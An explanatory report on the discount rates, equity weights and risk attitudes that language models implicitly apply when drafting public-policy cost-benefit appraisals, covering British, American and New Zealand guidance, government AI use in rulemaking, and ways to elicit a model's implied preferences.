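# The value judgments language models make when they appraise public policy

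## What policy appraisal values, and where language models now do it

Policy appraisal means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of policy or spending options before making a decision. British officials must do it before they commit large sums of public money, and American agencies must do it before they issue the most expensive regulations. Most of the work is forecasting and arithmetic, but the arithmetic needs a few numbers that express values: how much the future counts, whether a pound to a poor household counts for more than a pound to a rich one, and how much risk matters. Economists and officials used to supply those numbers. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now draft an appraisal in minutes, and the draft will contain such values even if nobody tells the model which to use. A model's default is the value it applies when its instructions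 don't specify one.

### The steps of an appraisal

Britain's appraisal procedure is set out in one public manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*. Officials first define the objective, including why the government needs to act, what it wants to change, and what would happen if it did nothing. They then draw up a long list of ways to reach the objective, drop the ones that would fail, and take forward a shortlist that always includes "business as usual" as a benchmark. Officials can compare only the options they have listed, so they are making judgments well before they calculate anything.

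Officials next monetise the effects, which means expressing them in pounds so that they can be added up. HM Treasury wants officials to count effects on everyone who lives in the United Kingdom, not just on the department's own budget. They start from market prices where these exist, and can often infer a price from behaviour where they don't. For example, if houses near green space sell for more than similar houses elsewhere, the difference gives a monetary value for the green space. Some effects, such as those on national security, are generally hard to price, so officials describe them in words or physical quantities.

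Costs and benefits arrive in different years, and discounting makes them comparable. Officials first remove general inflation, then reduce each future amount to its present value, which is what it is worth today. They do this using the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government reduces the weight of future social costs and benefits. At a discount rate r, an amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of X ÷ (1 + r)^t. HM Treasury sets a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, so £1,000 in year 5 is worth £842 now.

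An appraisal may also adjust for who gains by applying an equity weight, a multiplier that makes a pound of benefit count for more when it goes to a poorer person. HM Treasury's formula divides the country's median income by the median income of the group that benefits (after adjusting for household size) and raises the ratio to a power. That power, called inequality aversion (ε), sets how fast the weights rise as income falls. If it is zero, every pound counts the same.

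Appraisals also account for risk. Officials raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates to correct for the optimism common among people who plan projects. When an effect could turn out several ways, they can calculate its expected value by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results. Someone who judges an uncertain option by its expected value alone is risk neutral. Someone who is risk averse would exchange the option for a sure amount somewhat below its expected value. The sure amount that a person values exactly as highly as the uncertain option is the option's certainty equivalent.

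At the end, officials subtract the present value of the costs from the present value of the benefits and rank the options by the difference. HM Treasury treats this ranking as a first pass. What it calls a "balanced judgement" also takes into account effects without a price, the burden on public funds, the distribution of gains and the risks. It tells departments not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. It also asks for switching values, which show how far a key assumption would have to change before the preferred option was no longer the best.

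### Two options for £100 million

Suppose two options each cost £100 million now. Option A, perhaps a programme of road repairs, then yields benefits worth £20 million a year for 7 years. Option B, perhaps a flood wall, yields £7 million a year for 30 years. All amounts are in today's prices and the first year's benefit arrives a year from now. For a level yearly benefit over n years, the discounting formula adds up to:

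present value = yearly benefit × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

At 3.5% the multiplier is 6.115 for 7 years and 18.392 for 30, so A's benefits are worth £122.3 million today and B's £128.7 million. Both options are worth more than they cost, and B ranks higher. The table compares that result with four variations, each changing one thing.

| Assumptions | Benefits of A | Benefits of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
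| 3.5% discount rate, equal weights, no risk | £122.3m | £128.7m | B |
| 5.8% discount rate | £112.4m | £98.5m | A |
| 3.5%, B's beneficiaries 20% richer, ε = 1.3 | £122.3m | £101.6m | A |
| 3.5%, B uncertain, risk-neutral chooser | £122.3m | £128.7m | B |
| 3.5%, B uncertain, risk-averse chooser | £122.3m | £111.5m | A |

A higher discount rate counts against B because so much of its benefit comes late. At 5.8%, B's benefits no longer cover its cost. The ranking flips at a crossover rate of about 4.1%, where both options have a present value of just under £120 million. The crossover rate is only 0.6 of a percentage point above the Treasury's rate.

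The third row assumes that A's beneficiaries have the reference income and B's have 1.2 times as much. With ε at 1.3, the figure in HM Treasury's formula, a pound to B's group counts as (1 ÷ 1.2)^1.3, or 79p. B drops to £101.6 million, which reverses the ranking. Much smaller values would also reverse it. With the same incomes, any ε above roughly 0.28 is enough, and with ε at 1.3, an income gap of just over 4% is enough.

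In the last two rows, B is a gamble, with an even chance that its benefits are 1.5 times the estimate (£193.1 million) or half of it (£64.4 million). Its expected value is unchanged, so a risk-neutral chooser still picks B. A chooser with logarithmic utility over the project's payoff values every doubling of the payoff equally. Their certainty equivalent for an even gamble is the square root of the product of the two outcomes, here £111.5 million. This is less than A offers for sure, so they pick A.

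This result depends on applying logarithmic utility to the project's payoff. If the same chooser applied it to a national income of £3 trillion instead, and B's outcome were independent of the state of the economy, the deduction for risk would be about £700 on a project worth £128.7 million, and the chooser would again prefer B. Readers therefore need to know whose income or wealth the risk is measured against to judge how cautious an appraisal is.

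### Why no fact settles the choice

The flood wall and the roads are the same in the first and second rows of the table. Changing the weights also leaves the forecasts as they were and changes only the value of a pound to each group. Better engineering or forecasting would therefore not determine which row to use.

Research helps with part of the question. HM Treasury describes its 1.3 as an estimate, based on a review of international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it does not follow that a government should add up welfare instead of pounds, or that the very poorest should get no priority beyond what the formula gives them. HM Treasury seems to accept this, since it requires officials who use weights to show the unweighted figures too, so that ministers can see the difference. It leaves the choice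 of how much risk to accept entirely to decision makers.

Discounting also mixes facts with moral judgments. Economists can observe how impatient people are about their own money, and they can forecast how much richer the country will be in 2060. But whether a state should apply anyone's impatience to people not yet born is a moral question. The British discount rate is open to argument even inside government, and it went through an independent review, the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

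For a British civil servant, official guidance mostly settles the discount rate at 3.5%. That figure has authority because the government chose it on everyone's behalf, and a draft has the same authority only if the drafter used the official number.

A drafter can make every one of these choices without mentioning them, which makes them hard to see from the outside. Adding up benefits without discounting (£140 million for A, £210 million for B) amounts to a discount rate of zero. Leaving out equity weights sets ε to zero. Using only average outcomes assumes risk neutrality. The length of the appraisal period also matters. If a drafter put B in HM Treasury's ten-year category for proposals of no special type, its benefits would fall to £58.2 million, because the appraisal would omit twenty years of flood protection.

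A memo in plain prose can hide even more. Suppose it recommends A "because it delivers sooner" and gives no figures. If speed is the only reason, the recommendation makes sense only at a discount rate above 4.1%. That rate is an implied parameter, meaning a discount rate, level of inequality aversion or attitude to risk that would explain the advice. The same memo might also come from a mistake. HM Treasury warns officials against adding inflation to the discount rate when the benefits are already net of inflation, and someone who added 2% to 3.5% in this way would choose A too. A reviewer who wants to correct the memo has to find out whether it rests on a value or an error, since a minister may legitimately hold an unusual value.

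Human analysts also leave things unsaid. Language models differ partly in scale, because a single model can carry the same default into the papers of many teams. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, suggests in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that such defaults may come from the way people have written about a policy problem in the past. Ascher also points out that a model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. A department's appraisals could therefore have a consistent bias that nobody chose, or no consistent value at all, and reading a single draft would not show which.

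### What governments have used models for

There is a fair amount of evidence that governments use language models to write and check documents, but very little that they use them for the separate job of appraising options.

The best-known case of using a language model to write policy is at the US Department of Transportation. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on departmental records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He then had it produce a mock proposal, though one employee recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft and that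 a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues, "We want good enough." By then, according to one staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

ProPublica did not report any cost-benefit analysis by Gemini, so this is drafting rather than appraisal. But the two are less distinct than they seem. One employee remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into the preambles of such documents "word salad", yet the preamble is where an agency explains why it chose one rule over another, so it is probably where any value judgment would be stated openly.

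Other American agencies use models for parts of rulemaking. The Treasury Department has listed a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, as Ascher notes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a model that sorts public comments by whether the writer supports a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that the Environmental Protection Agency's use of AI lagged behind its stated intentions as of April.

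Britain has been most open about using AI to check appraisals. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises departments' impact assessments for new regulations, tried out AI tools for some months and published its impressions in December 2025. The tools took good minutes, searched hundreds of the committee's past opinions far faster than staff could, and wrote acceptable first drafts of routine documents in the house style. Staff also built a master prompt to generate draft opinions, but had trouble calibrating how strict it should be. The model objected to everything under a strict prompt and missed real gaps in the analysis once they relaxed it.

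The committee's main reservation is that AI can check whether an assessment has followed the Green Book's method but cannot judge whether the assumptions behind a cost-benefit analysis are defensible in the actual policy context. The committee added "at least for now!", and models have improved a great deal in the year since, so the reservation may already apply less to assumptions of fact, such as how many firms a rule will affect. A more capable model does not obviously help with assumptions of value. It will have more information about which discount rates governments have chosen and why, but somebody will still have to decide which rate this government ought to use.

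The committee was also considering a tool that would give departments automated feedback on an assessment before the formal review, and wondered whether this would improve analysis or "just teach people to game the system". Less obviously, if the tool flagged some discount rates but not others, departments would also learn its defaults and write their assessments to match.

Scout is a British tool for checking proposals for big construction and technology projects after people have appraised them. The government case study *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects* describes how it compares a project's papers with the handbooks that human reviewers use. A single review can involve as many as 150 documents. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which runs the reviews, says Scout halves the time teams need to prepare.

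### The closest cases to appraisal proper

Virginia has gone furthest. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025) announces a review of the state's regulations with "agentic" AI, meaning models that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. The official in charge was Reeve Bull, director of the Office of Regulatory Management. He writes in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that in tests the tools produced a very preliminary cost-benefit analysis of an existing regulation in about 20 seconds, and a more thorough one, with studies from the web, in 15 to 20 minutes. When the tools found no source, they made an "educated guess" and disclosed this. Officials could use the results to make a "heat map" of regulations with high costs or low benefits and decide which to examine more closely. Bull adds that no agency would want to rely on the AI analysis alone.

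This is appraisal in all but the final decision, because a model estimates costs and benefits and the results steer officials' attention. Bull mentions no discount rate, equity weights or treatment of risk. The promise to disclose guesses might not reveal these choices either, because it covers facts for which the tool can find no source, and discount rates of 3% and 7% both have many respectable sources. A regulation with costs now and benefits in twenty years could move from one end of the heat map to the other depending on which rate the tool used.

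It is unclear how widely Virginia's agencies relied on such estimates. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management states in its *End of Administration Report* (2026) that agencies used AI tools in the second half of 2025 to help review existing regulations, and it lists assessing "regulatory benefits and costs" among the tools' capabilities. The office also counts more than a thousand economic analyses of new regulations and guidance since 2022, but it does not credit those to AI, and most of that period came before the pilot.

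The programme has since lost its legal basis. Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed *Executive Order 17 (2026)* on 30 June 2026. From the next day, it rescinded the order behind the pilot, the earlier order that required a cost-benefit analysis of every new regulation, all guidance on the pilot, and the state's manual on economic analysis. The new order does not ban AI. It assigns the economic analysis of proposed regulations to the state's Department of Planning and Budget, which has 45 days to do it in the standard process.

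Britain's Government Digital Service has published a framework for valuing the benefits of digital projects, for use alongside the Green Book. It cites potential savings of £6.3 billion a year across the Civil Service, including £5.2 billion from productivity gains. According to Digital Watch's *Government Digital Service and DSIT publish Digital and Data Benefits framework*, analysts produced this forecast by having a language model read 200,000 job descriptions and identify more than 1.5 million tasks. Deciding how to discount the savings, or how much to value different people's time, remains a separate step.

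In the American case that affected spending most directly, ChatGPT classified grants but did not appraise them. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gave it descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that they asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each grant fell under diversity, equity and inclusion. Officials had already decided to cut such grants, and the model did not weigh costs against benefits.

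As of late 2026, there seems to be no public record of a government letting a language model take a spending appraisal from options to recommendation, with the model's own discount rate, weights or attitude to risk deciding the outcome. This is limited reassurance, because officials already have access to language models. The Treasury, which writes the Green Book, gives ministers and staff an assistant built on Claude and ChatGPT, according to a June 2026 ministerial answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Treasury* (2026). The answer does not describe what they use the assistant for.

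Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, writes that it is "no longer hypothetical" that US federal agencies use AI to write regulations. Yet agencies do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, and readers may not be able to tell. Her abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), is about legal challenges, since nobody can contest the use of AI in a rule without knowing about it. The lack of disclosure would also make it hard to find out where a discount rate came from.

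Polished presentation could make the gap worse. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) argues that if agencies' incentives stay as they are, AI may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Readers are less likely to question an appraisal with forty references and a tidy table than a rough one, whatever discount rate it used. As a simple precaution in rulemaking, Ascher proposes showing the prompts to whoever reviews the output. For an appraisal, the prompts would at least show whether anybody had specified a discount rate.

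## The rates and weights that official guidance sets

A reviewer needs to know the official discount rate on the date of a draft to tell whether the rate in it is the model's own or the government's. Britain's official rate was 3.5%, the rate used to compare the road repairs with the flood wall, until 28 October 2026, when the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut to 3% in the Budget, as the University of York (2026) reported. At 3%, the flood wall's lead over the roads grows from about £6 million to about £13 million.

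The cut followed a review for HM Treasury by two economists, Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter, who reported in June. They broke the old rate into its components and derived a new rate from them, so the old derivation needs explaining first.

### How Britain arrived at 3.5%

The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, builds a social discount rate out of separate reasons for giving future benefits less weight. The British version is:

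r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly reduction that society makes merely because a benefit comes later. Growth in consumption per person is g, and μ measures how fast an extra pound loses its value as people consume more. L is an allowance for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals normally leave out. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force from February, filled in the numbers:

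r = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The growth term, μg, makes up most of the 3.5% discount rate. Suppose an extra pound is worth c^−μ to someone whose consumption is c. If consumption grows at rate g, the worth of that pound falls by about μg a year. With μ at 1 and growth at 2%, people in 30 years will consume 1.8 times as much as they do now, and an extra pound will be worth 55% of what it is worth today. At the full 3.5%, a pound due in 30 years counts as 36p, compared with 64p without the growth term.

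More than half of the old rate came from a forecast that people will be richer, and only a seventh from impatience. Everyday explanations tend to give impatience the larger role. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a roundtable from November 2026, the first explanation of discounting is that children count down the days to their birthdays. A draft that justifies 3.5% this way states the rate correctly but gets most of the reason for it wrong.

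The evidence HM Treasury cited would have allowed quite different discount rates. Its plausible range for δ ran from 0% to 1%, its estimates of μ from 1 to 1.5, and its growth figures from 1.7% to 2.2%. With L held at 1%, the lowest figures give a rate of 2.7% and the highest give 5.3%. The roads overtake the flood wall at about 4.1%, well inside that range.

The February rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125 because the future values of the terms in the formula are uncertain. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a pound in 100 years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than 1p at 5%. The average, which comes almost entirely from the 1% case, is about 19p. This corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint.

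Each of these lower rates applies only to the years in its own band. A benefit in year 50 is discounted at 3.5% for 30 years and at 3% for the other 20, so each pound has a present value of 19.7p. Someone who reads "3% after 30 years" and applies 3% to all 50 years gets 22.8p, about 16% too much.

Health had a separate rate of 1.5%, which is the old formula without the growth term. HM Treasury reasoned that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. Freeman and Groom would prefer to discount health at the standard rate and let its value in pounds grow by about 2% a year. The two methods give nearly the same answer under the February figures. A health benefit worth £1,000 at today's values, arriving in year 30, has a present value of £640 with the separate health rate and £645 with Freeman and Groom's method. Using both would count the same adjustment twice.

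### Weights for richer and poorer people

The equity weight formula applies the idea behind μ to people with different incomes in the same year:

weight = (reference income ÷ group's income)^ε

With the February Green Book's ε of 1.3 and median income as the reference, a pound counts as £2.46 if it goes to a group on half the median and 41p if it goes to a group on twice the median.

Britain was therefore using two numbers for much the same thing. It assumed that the value of extra money falls as income rises, at a rate of 1 when comparing people today with richer people later, and 1.3 when comparing rich and poor people now. Using 1.3 in the February version of the Ramsey rule would have given a discount rate of 4.1%. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, largely for simplicity. This would change equity weights only slightly, with a pound at half the median income counting as £2.38.

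Whether a department uses weights at all matters far more, because without them that pound counts as £1 instead of £2.46. Freeman and Groom found that departments use weights inconsistently, and they recommend using them routinely in government appraisals. An unweighted draft did not break the February guidance, under which the official ε was in effect 1.3 in an appraisal with weights and zero in one without. A reviewer would need to know what the department normally does before calling such a draft a departure from official practice.

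The reference income can also matter. If mean income is 20% above the median, switching the reference from the median to the mean multiplies every weight by 1.2^1.3, or about 1.27. The ranking of two groups stays the same, but weighted benefits rise by 27% relative to any cost that officials leave unweighted. Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to consider this choice carefully.

### Where risk enters

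British guidance deals with risk at several points in an appraisal, so a drafter can easily count it twice.

The OTR Group's *Optimism Bias*, a guide for project managers, quotes the Green Book's definition of optimism bias: "the proven tendency for appraisals to be over-optimistic about key assumptions." Officials have to correct for it explicitly in their forecasts of costs, benefits and project durations. Even an official who didn't mind risk would need this correction, because without it the expected values are wrong.

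The corrected forecasts then go into the present value formula as expected costs and benefits. This step is risk neutral, and risk aversion is included in the L component of the discount rate.

For a long time many economists thought L needed no such element. Under the Arrow-Lind theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published in 1970, a government can ignore a project's risk when it spreads the gains and losses over so many taxpayers that each one's share is tiny. This is true only if the project's outcome is independent of the wider economy, and for many public projects it isn't. A new railway, for example, earns most when the economy is booming and people least need the extra money. Spreading the gains and losses doesn't remove this systematic risk. Freeman and Groom find the theorem difficult to support on the latest evidence. They would keep L at 1% but treat it as a charge for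 systematic risk, and account for catastrophes, obsolescence and the rest elsewhere.

Adding one percentage point a year to the discount rate for risk takes about a quarter off the value of a benefit 30 years away, so the official approach is noticeably risk-averse, even though the table of costs and benefits shows only averages. Because the full rate already adjusts for risk, a draft shouldn't use it to discount benefits that have been converted to their certainty equivalents. Freeman and Groom describe the two methods as alternative ways of making the same adjustment.

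A few projects bring their largest benefits when the country as a whole is doing badly. The review's main example is pandemic preparedness, along with measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Since an extra pound is worth more when people are poorer, such projects should have a lower rate than a riskless one, and the review proposes an L of −0.5%, for a total rate of 1.5%. At that rate, a benefit in year 30 is worth 55% more than at 3%. Departments would need the Treasury's agreement to use it. The flood wall probably wouldn't qualify if it protected a single town, because a local flood does not usually coincide with a national slump.

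### The case for 3%

Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5% and change almost everything else. The old growth figure of 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999, and they replace it with 1.5%, in line with official long-term forecasts and the last 50 years of British data. They raise μ from 1 to 1.25 because newer studies put it between 1 and 1.5. They also add a term, R, for rare economic disasters:

δ + μg + R = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

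The disaster term is negative because there is a small chance that people in the future will be much poorer than now. That chance makes a benefit that is certain to arrive worth more, so its discount rate should be lower.

They round the result up to 2%, because they don't think such a simple formula should be taken literally and because other evidence points to about 2%. The government's inflation-linked bonds paid between 1.7% and 2.2% above inflation in June 2026, depending on maturity. Adding 1% for systematic risk gives 3%.

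Nearly all of the half-point cut comes from the new disaster term. Slower growth contributes little because the higher μ nearly offsets the lower g in the formula. The growth term falls only from 2% to 1.875%. The disaster term is also one of the least certain numbers in the review, with a plausible range from −1% to 0%.

The risk charge is a compromise too. A standard model of how a project's returns move with consumption supports a charge of about 0.5% once it allows for disasters, while evidence from financial markets suggests 1.9%. Economists and other stakeholders who answered the reviewers' survey suggested about 1%, and guidance in comparable countries mostly lies between 0% and 2%.

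The review recommends a rate of 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. The rate falls more gradually than in the February guidance because the reviewers fitted it to British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, whereas the old schedule relied on historic American interest rates. Beyond 125 years, they would have officials analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate.

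Freeman and Groom's most contestable proposal is to end sensitivity analysis on the discount rate. The February guidance instructed officials to run any appraisal covering more than 50 years a second time with δ, the rate of pure time preference, set to zero. It drew on the Stern Review, the 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, which argued that pure time preference is ethically indefensible when a decision irreversibly moves wealth from future people to present ones. Freeman and Groom reply that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that officials can show fairness between generations better by publishing the undiscounted benefits for each year.

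Requiring a single official discount rate would stop departments from picking whichever rate suits their project. But the same review describes long-term appraisals as "hypersensitive" to the discount rate, and a minister who sees only one result can't tell how much it depends on that rate. A reviewer can address both points by keeping the official calculation at the official rate and running other rates separately to check how the draft reached its recommendation.

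The Treasury signalled in early September that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026), and did so in the October Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, as the University of York reported, and committed to reviewing the rate every five years. This doesn't make every June proposal official, so a reviewer who needs the current ε, health rate or long-term rates should take them from the documents the Treasury revised on 28 October.

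### Time preference or the return on capital

Every number so far is a social time preference rate, which is based on how society values benefits at different times. The rival approach, the social opportunity cost of capital, starts from what the money would have earned if left in the private sector. Britain used the second approach until 2003, according to HM Treasury's terms of reference for the review.

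The argument for using the return on capital is that if private investment earns 7% a year and a public project earns 4%, moving money from the first to the second leaves the country poorer, including the future people the project was meant to help. Britain also had practical reasons, because in the early 1970s the Treasury was trying to deal with nationalised industries that earned much less than private firms.

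Supporters of time preference answer that the 7% rate is a poor measure of what society gives up. Part of it compensates investors for risk, and taxes leave savers with less than an investment yields. Public spending also doesn't always displace an equal amount of investment, since taxpayers may pay for it by consuming less. The *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* by CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended that Britain keep a time preference rate.

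Officials can account for both sides' concerns by converting any displaced investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discounting everything at the time preference rate. Suppose £1 of private investment would have paid 7p a year for ever. At a time preference rate of 3%, that stream is worth 7 ÷ 3, or £2.33. The £100 million for the flood wall would then have a true cost of £233 million if it came entirely out of private investment, and the project would fail, whereas it would cost £100 million and pass if the money came entirely out of consumption. Much of the dispute then becomes a factual one about how much investment public spending displaces, which depends on how the government raises the money and how easily capital flows in from abroad.

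Freeman and Groom think the time preference and market approaches are closer than the dispute suggests, provided that people compare rates carrying the same risk. For a riskless benefit, their time preference estimate is 1.875% and the market figure is about 2%. The gap widens when they add risk, with totals of roughly 2.4% for time preference and 3.9% for the market. Their 3% rate lies between these totals, somewhat nearer to time preference.

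Comparisons that treat inflation inconsistently make the gap look larger. A participant in the York Health Economics Consortium roundtable contrasted the Treasury's 3% rate with a five-year government bond yield of around 5%, but the bond yield includes compensation for inflation and the Treasury's rate doesn't. The proper comparison is with yields on inflation-linked bonds, which are close to 2%, below the Treasury's rate.

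### The United States and New Zealand

American guidance long avoided choosing between the two approaches. Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in September 2003, tells federal agencies to analyse major regulations at a discount rate of 3%, based on the real return on long-term government debt, and again at 7%, an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital. Of the two £100 million options, the flood wall ranks higher at 3% and the roads rank higher at 7%, so an agency could follow the circular and still have no official ranking.

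In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the circular. The new version set a main rate of 2%, mostly because the real return on government debt had fallen since 2003. It dropped the 7% rate and instead told agencies to convert displaced investment into consumption. It also allowed agencies to weight benefits by income, with an elasticity of 1.4, slightly above Britain's 1.3. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to describe separately who gains and loses, without weights.

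In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation that required the budget office to revoke the 2023 revision and reinstate the 2003 circular. This restored the 3% and 7% discount rates and removed the income weights. Nothing in economic research between 2023 and 2025 would explain the reversal.

New Zealand's Treasury moved the other way in October 2024, when it replaced a default discount rate of 5% with 2% for non-commercial proposals, falling to 1.5% after 30 years and 1% after 100. Officials must also show the results at 8%, which keeps the return on capital as a check. Freeman and Groom advise nearly the opposite: settling on one rate and no longer testing others. The roads would rank ahead of the flood wall at 8%, so a New Zealand minister would learn that the choice depends on the discount rate, while a British minister might not under the review's proposals.

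All the discount rates in the table are net of inflation.

| Guidance and date | Main rate | Later years | Other values | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2026 | 3.5% | 3% from year 31, 2.5% from year 76 | Health 1.5%; ε = 1.3 | Revised 28 October 2026 |
| UK, Freeman and Groom, June 2026 | 3% | 2.5% from year 31, 2.25% from year 76 | Social insurance 1.5%; μ = ε = 1.25 | Advice, adopted in part |
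| UK, 28 October 2026 | 3% | See revised guidance | See revised guidance | Current |
| US, Circular A-4, September 2003 | 3% and 7% | Optional test at a lower rate | No income weights | Reinstated in 2025 |
| US, Circular A-4, November 2023 | 2% | Declines slowly | Optional weights, elasticity 1.4 | Revoked in 2025 |
| New Zealand, October 2024 | 2% | 1.5% from year 31, 1% from year 101 | Test at 8% | Replaced the 5% default |

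### Which benchmark a draft departs from

A discount rate of 2% is one percentage point below Britain's current rate, equal to New Zealand's, and equal to an American rate that no longer applies. The claim that a model "discounts too little" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies a country and a date. Rates can also differ between public bodies in the same country. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are good value for England's health service, and its 2022 manual sets a rate of 3.5% for both costs and health effects in the standard case, although the Treasury's health rate at the time was 1.5%. In November, participants at the York Health Economics Consortium roundtable were still discussing what the Treasury's cut would mean for NICE.

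Dates matter especially for language models, which learn from text written before some cutoff. Britain's 3.5% rate stood from 2003 until October 2026 and appears in two decades of business cases, textbooks and consultants' reports. The 3% rate that replaced it is a few weeks old. A model that relies on its training will probably give the old figure, and one that searches the web will find far more pages with the old figure than the new one. Even HM Treasury's official page for *The Green Book* needs care. The page dates from 2013 and records new or updated editions in 2018, 2020, 2022 and twice in 2026, and the two from 2026 have the same title.

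If a British appraisal from December 2026 uses a discount rate of 3.5% and cites the Green Book, the model has probably learned an outdated figure. The error doesn't show that the model gives the future less weight than the Treasury does. A rate of 7% there suggests American guidance. A rate of 3% is harder to trace. It is Britain's current rate, but it is also the lower of the two American rates from 2003, Britain's old rate for years 31 to 75, and the rate that Britain's old guidance used to test very long projects without pure time preference. Because a draft can match the official figure by accident, a reviewer should check which document the figure came from even when it is correct.

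## How to ask a model for a preference and test the answer

A reviewer can trace a discount rate to its source only if the draft states one, and many drafts will recommend an option without doing so. A department choosing between models may also want to know their defaults before anyone drafts anything. In both cases somebody has to elicit the value, which means inferring the model's preference from its answers to questions or choices designed for that purpose. The three main ways to do this can give different results for the same model.

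### Asking, offering choices and working backwards

The simplest way is to ask the model which discount rate it would use for a British flood wall. In December 2026, a good answer is 3%, with a reference to the revised Green Book. This shows that the model can recall the guidance or find it, but not which rate it would apply in a memo if nobody had mentioned discounting.

The values a model endorses in the abstract can differ from the ones that explain its choices. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. The models then chose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. For Llama 3.1 405B, the value rankings from the two tests had a correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

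The second method is to vary the options until the model switches its choice. With the two £100 million options, an auditor could leave the roads unchanged and vary the flood wall's yearly benefit. If the model picks the roads when the wall yields £7 million a year and the wall when it yields £8 million, its implied discount rate lies between about 4.1% and 5.8%, the crossover rates for those two pairs. Varying the benefit in smaller steps would narrow the range.

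If the options differ in several ways, the auditor needs a statistical model to separate the effects. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and four other features. They estimated how strongly each feature affected the choice and divided this by the effect of price to get the model's implied willingness to pay, the most it would spend on the user's behalf for that feature. Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied willingness to pay for a harbour view was HK$264 a night.

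The third route is to work out which values would explain the advice a model gives. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking advice on saving and investing. They gave the prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year. They then looked for the levels of patience and risk aversion at which a standard economic model would produce similar saving and investing.

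The best-fitting yearly discount factor was 1.034, so next year's welfare would count for 3.4% more than this year's. In the Ramsey rule, that would be a pure time preference of about −3.3%. Hardly anyone would defend that number, and GPT-5.2 may not have weighed the future in this way. The calculation treats other influences on the model's advice as patience. GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb, with 31% of its recommended saving rates falling on multiples of 10%. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that it may recommend high rates because people tend to save less than their targets.

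Replacing the public's prompts with a structured one that set out the person's finances and the economic assumptions lowered the discount factor to 0.990. This raised the same model's pure time preference by more than four percentage points, to about +1%. Someone who has only a finished memo still has to work backwards from its advice to infer a preference, but the result is better treated as a summary of the advice than as a fact about the model.

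### Design choices that change the answer

An auditor should test the model in the role it will have in the department, because the same model may reasonably give different answers as an official, an adviser or a citizen answering a survey. An official should follow guidance, an adviser should serve the client, and a citizen can want whatever they like. Reusens and colleagues had models choose rooms for a hotel guest. When they added that the guest's company was paying for everything, the value that Gemini 3.1 Pro put on access to the hotel's club rose from HK$849 a night to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The calculation divides by the effect of price, which presumably became tiny once the guest wasn't paying. When they described the guest as a student on a tight budget, the model always took the cheaper room.

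It also matters whether the model can reason before it answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments by answering with a single token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. This let them directly read the scores that some models assigned to each option. The method measures a quick answer precisely, but a model drafting an appraisal normally works through the problem first.

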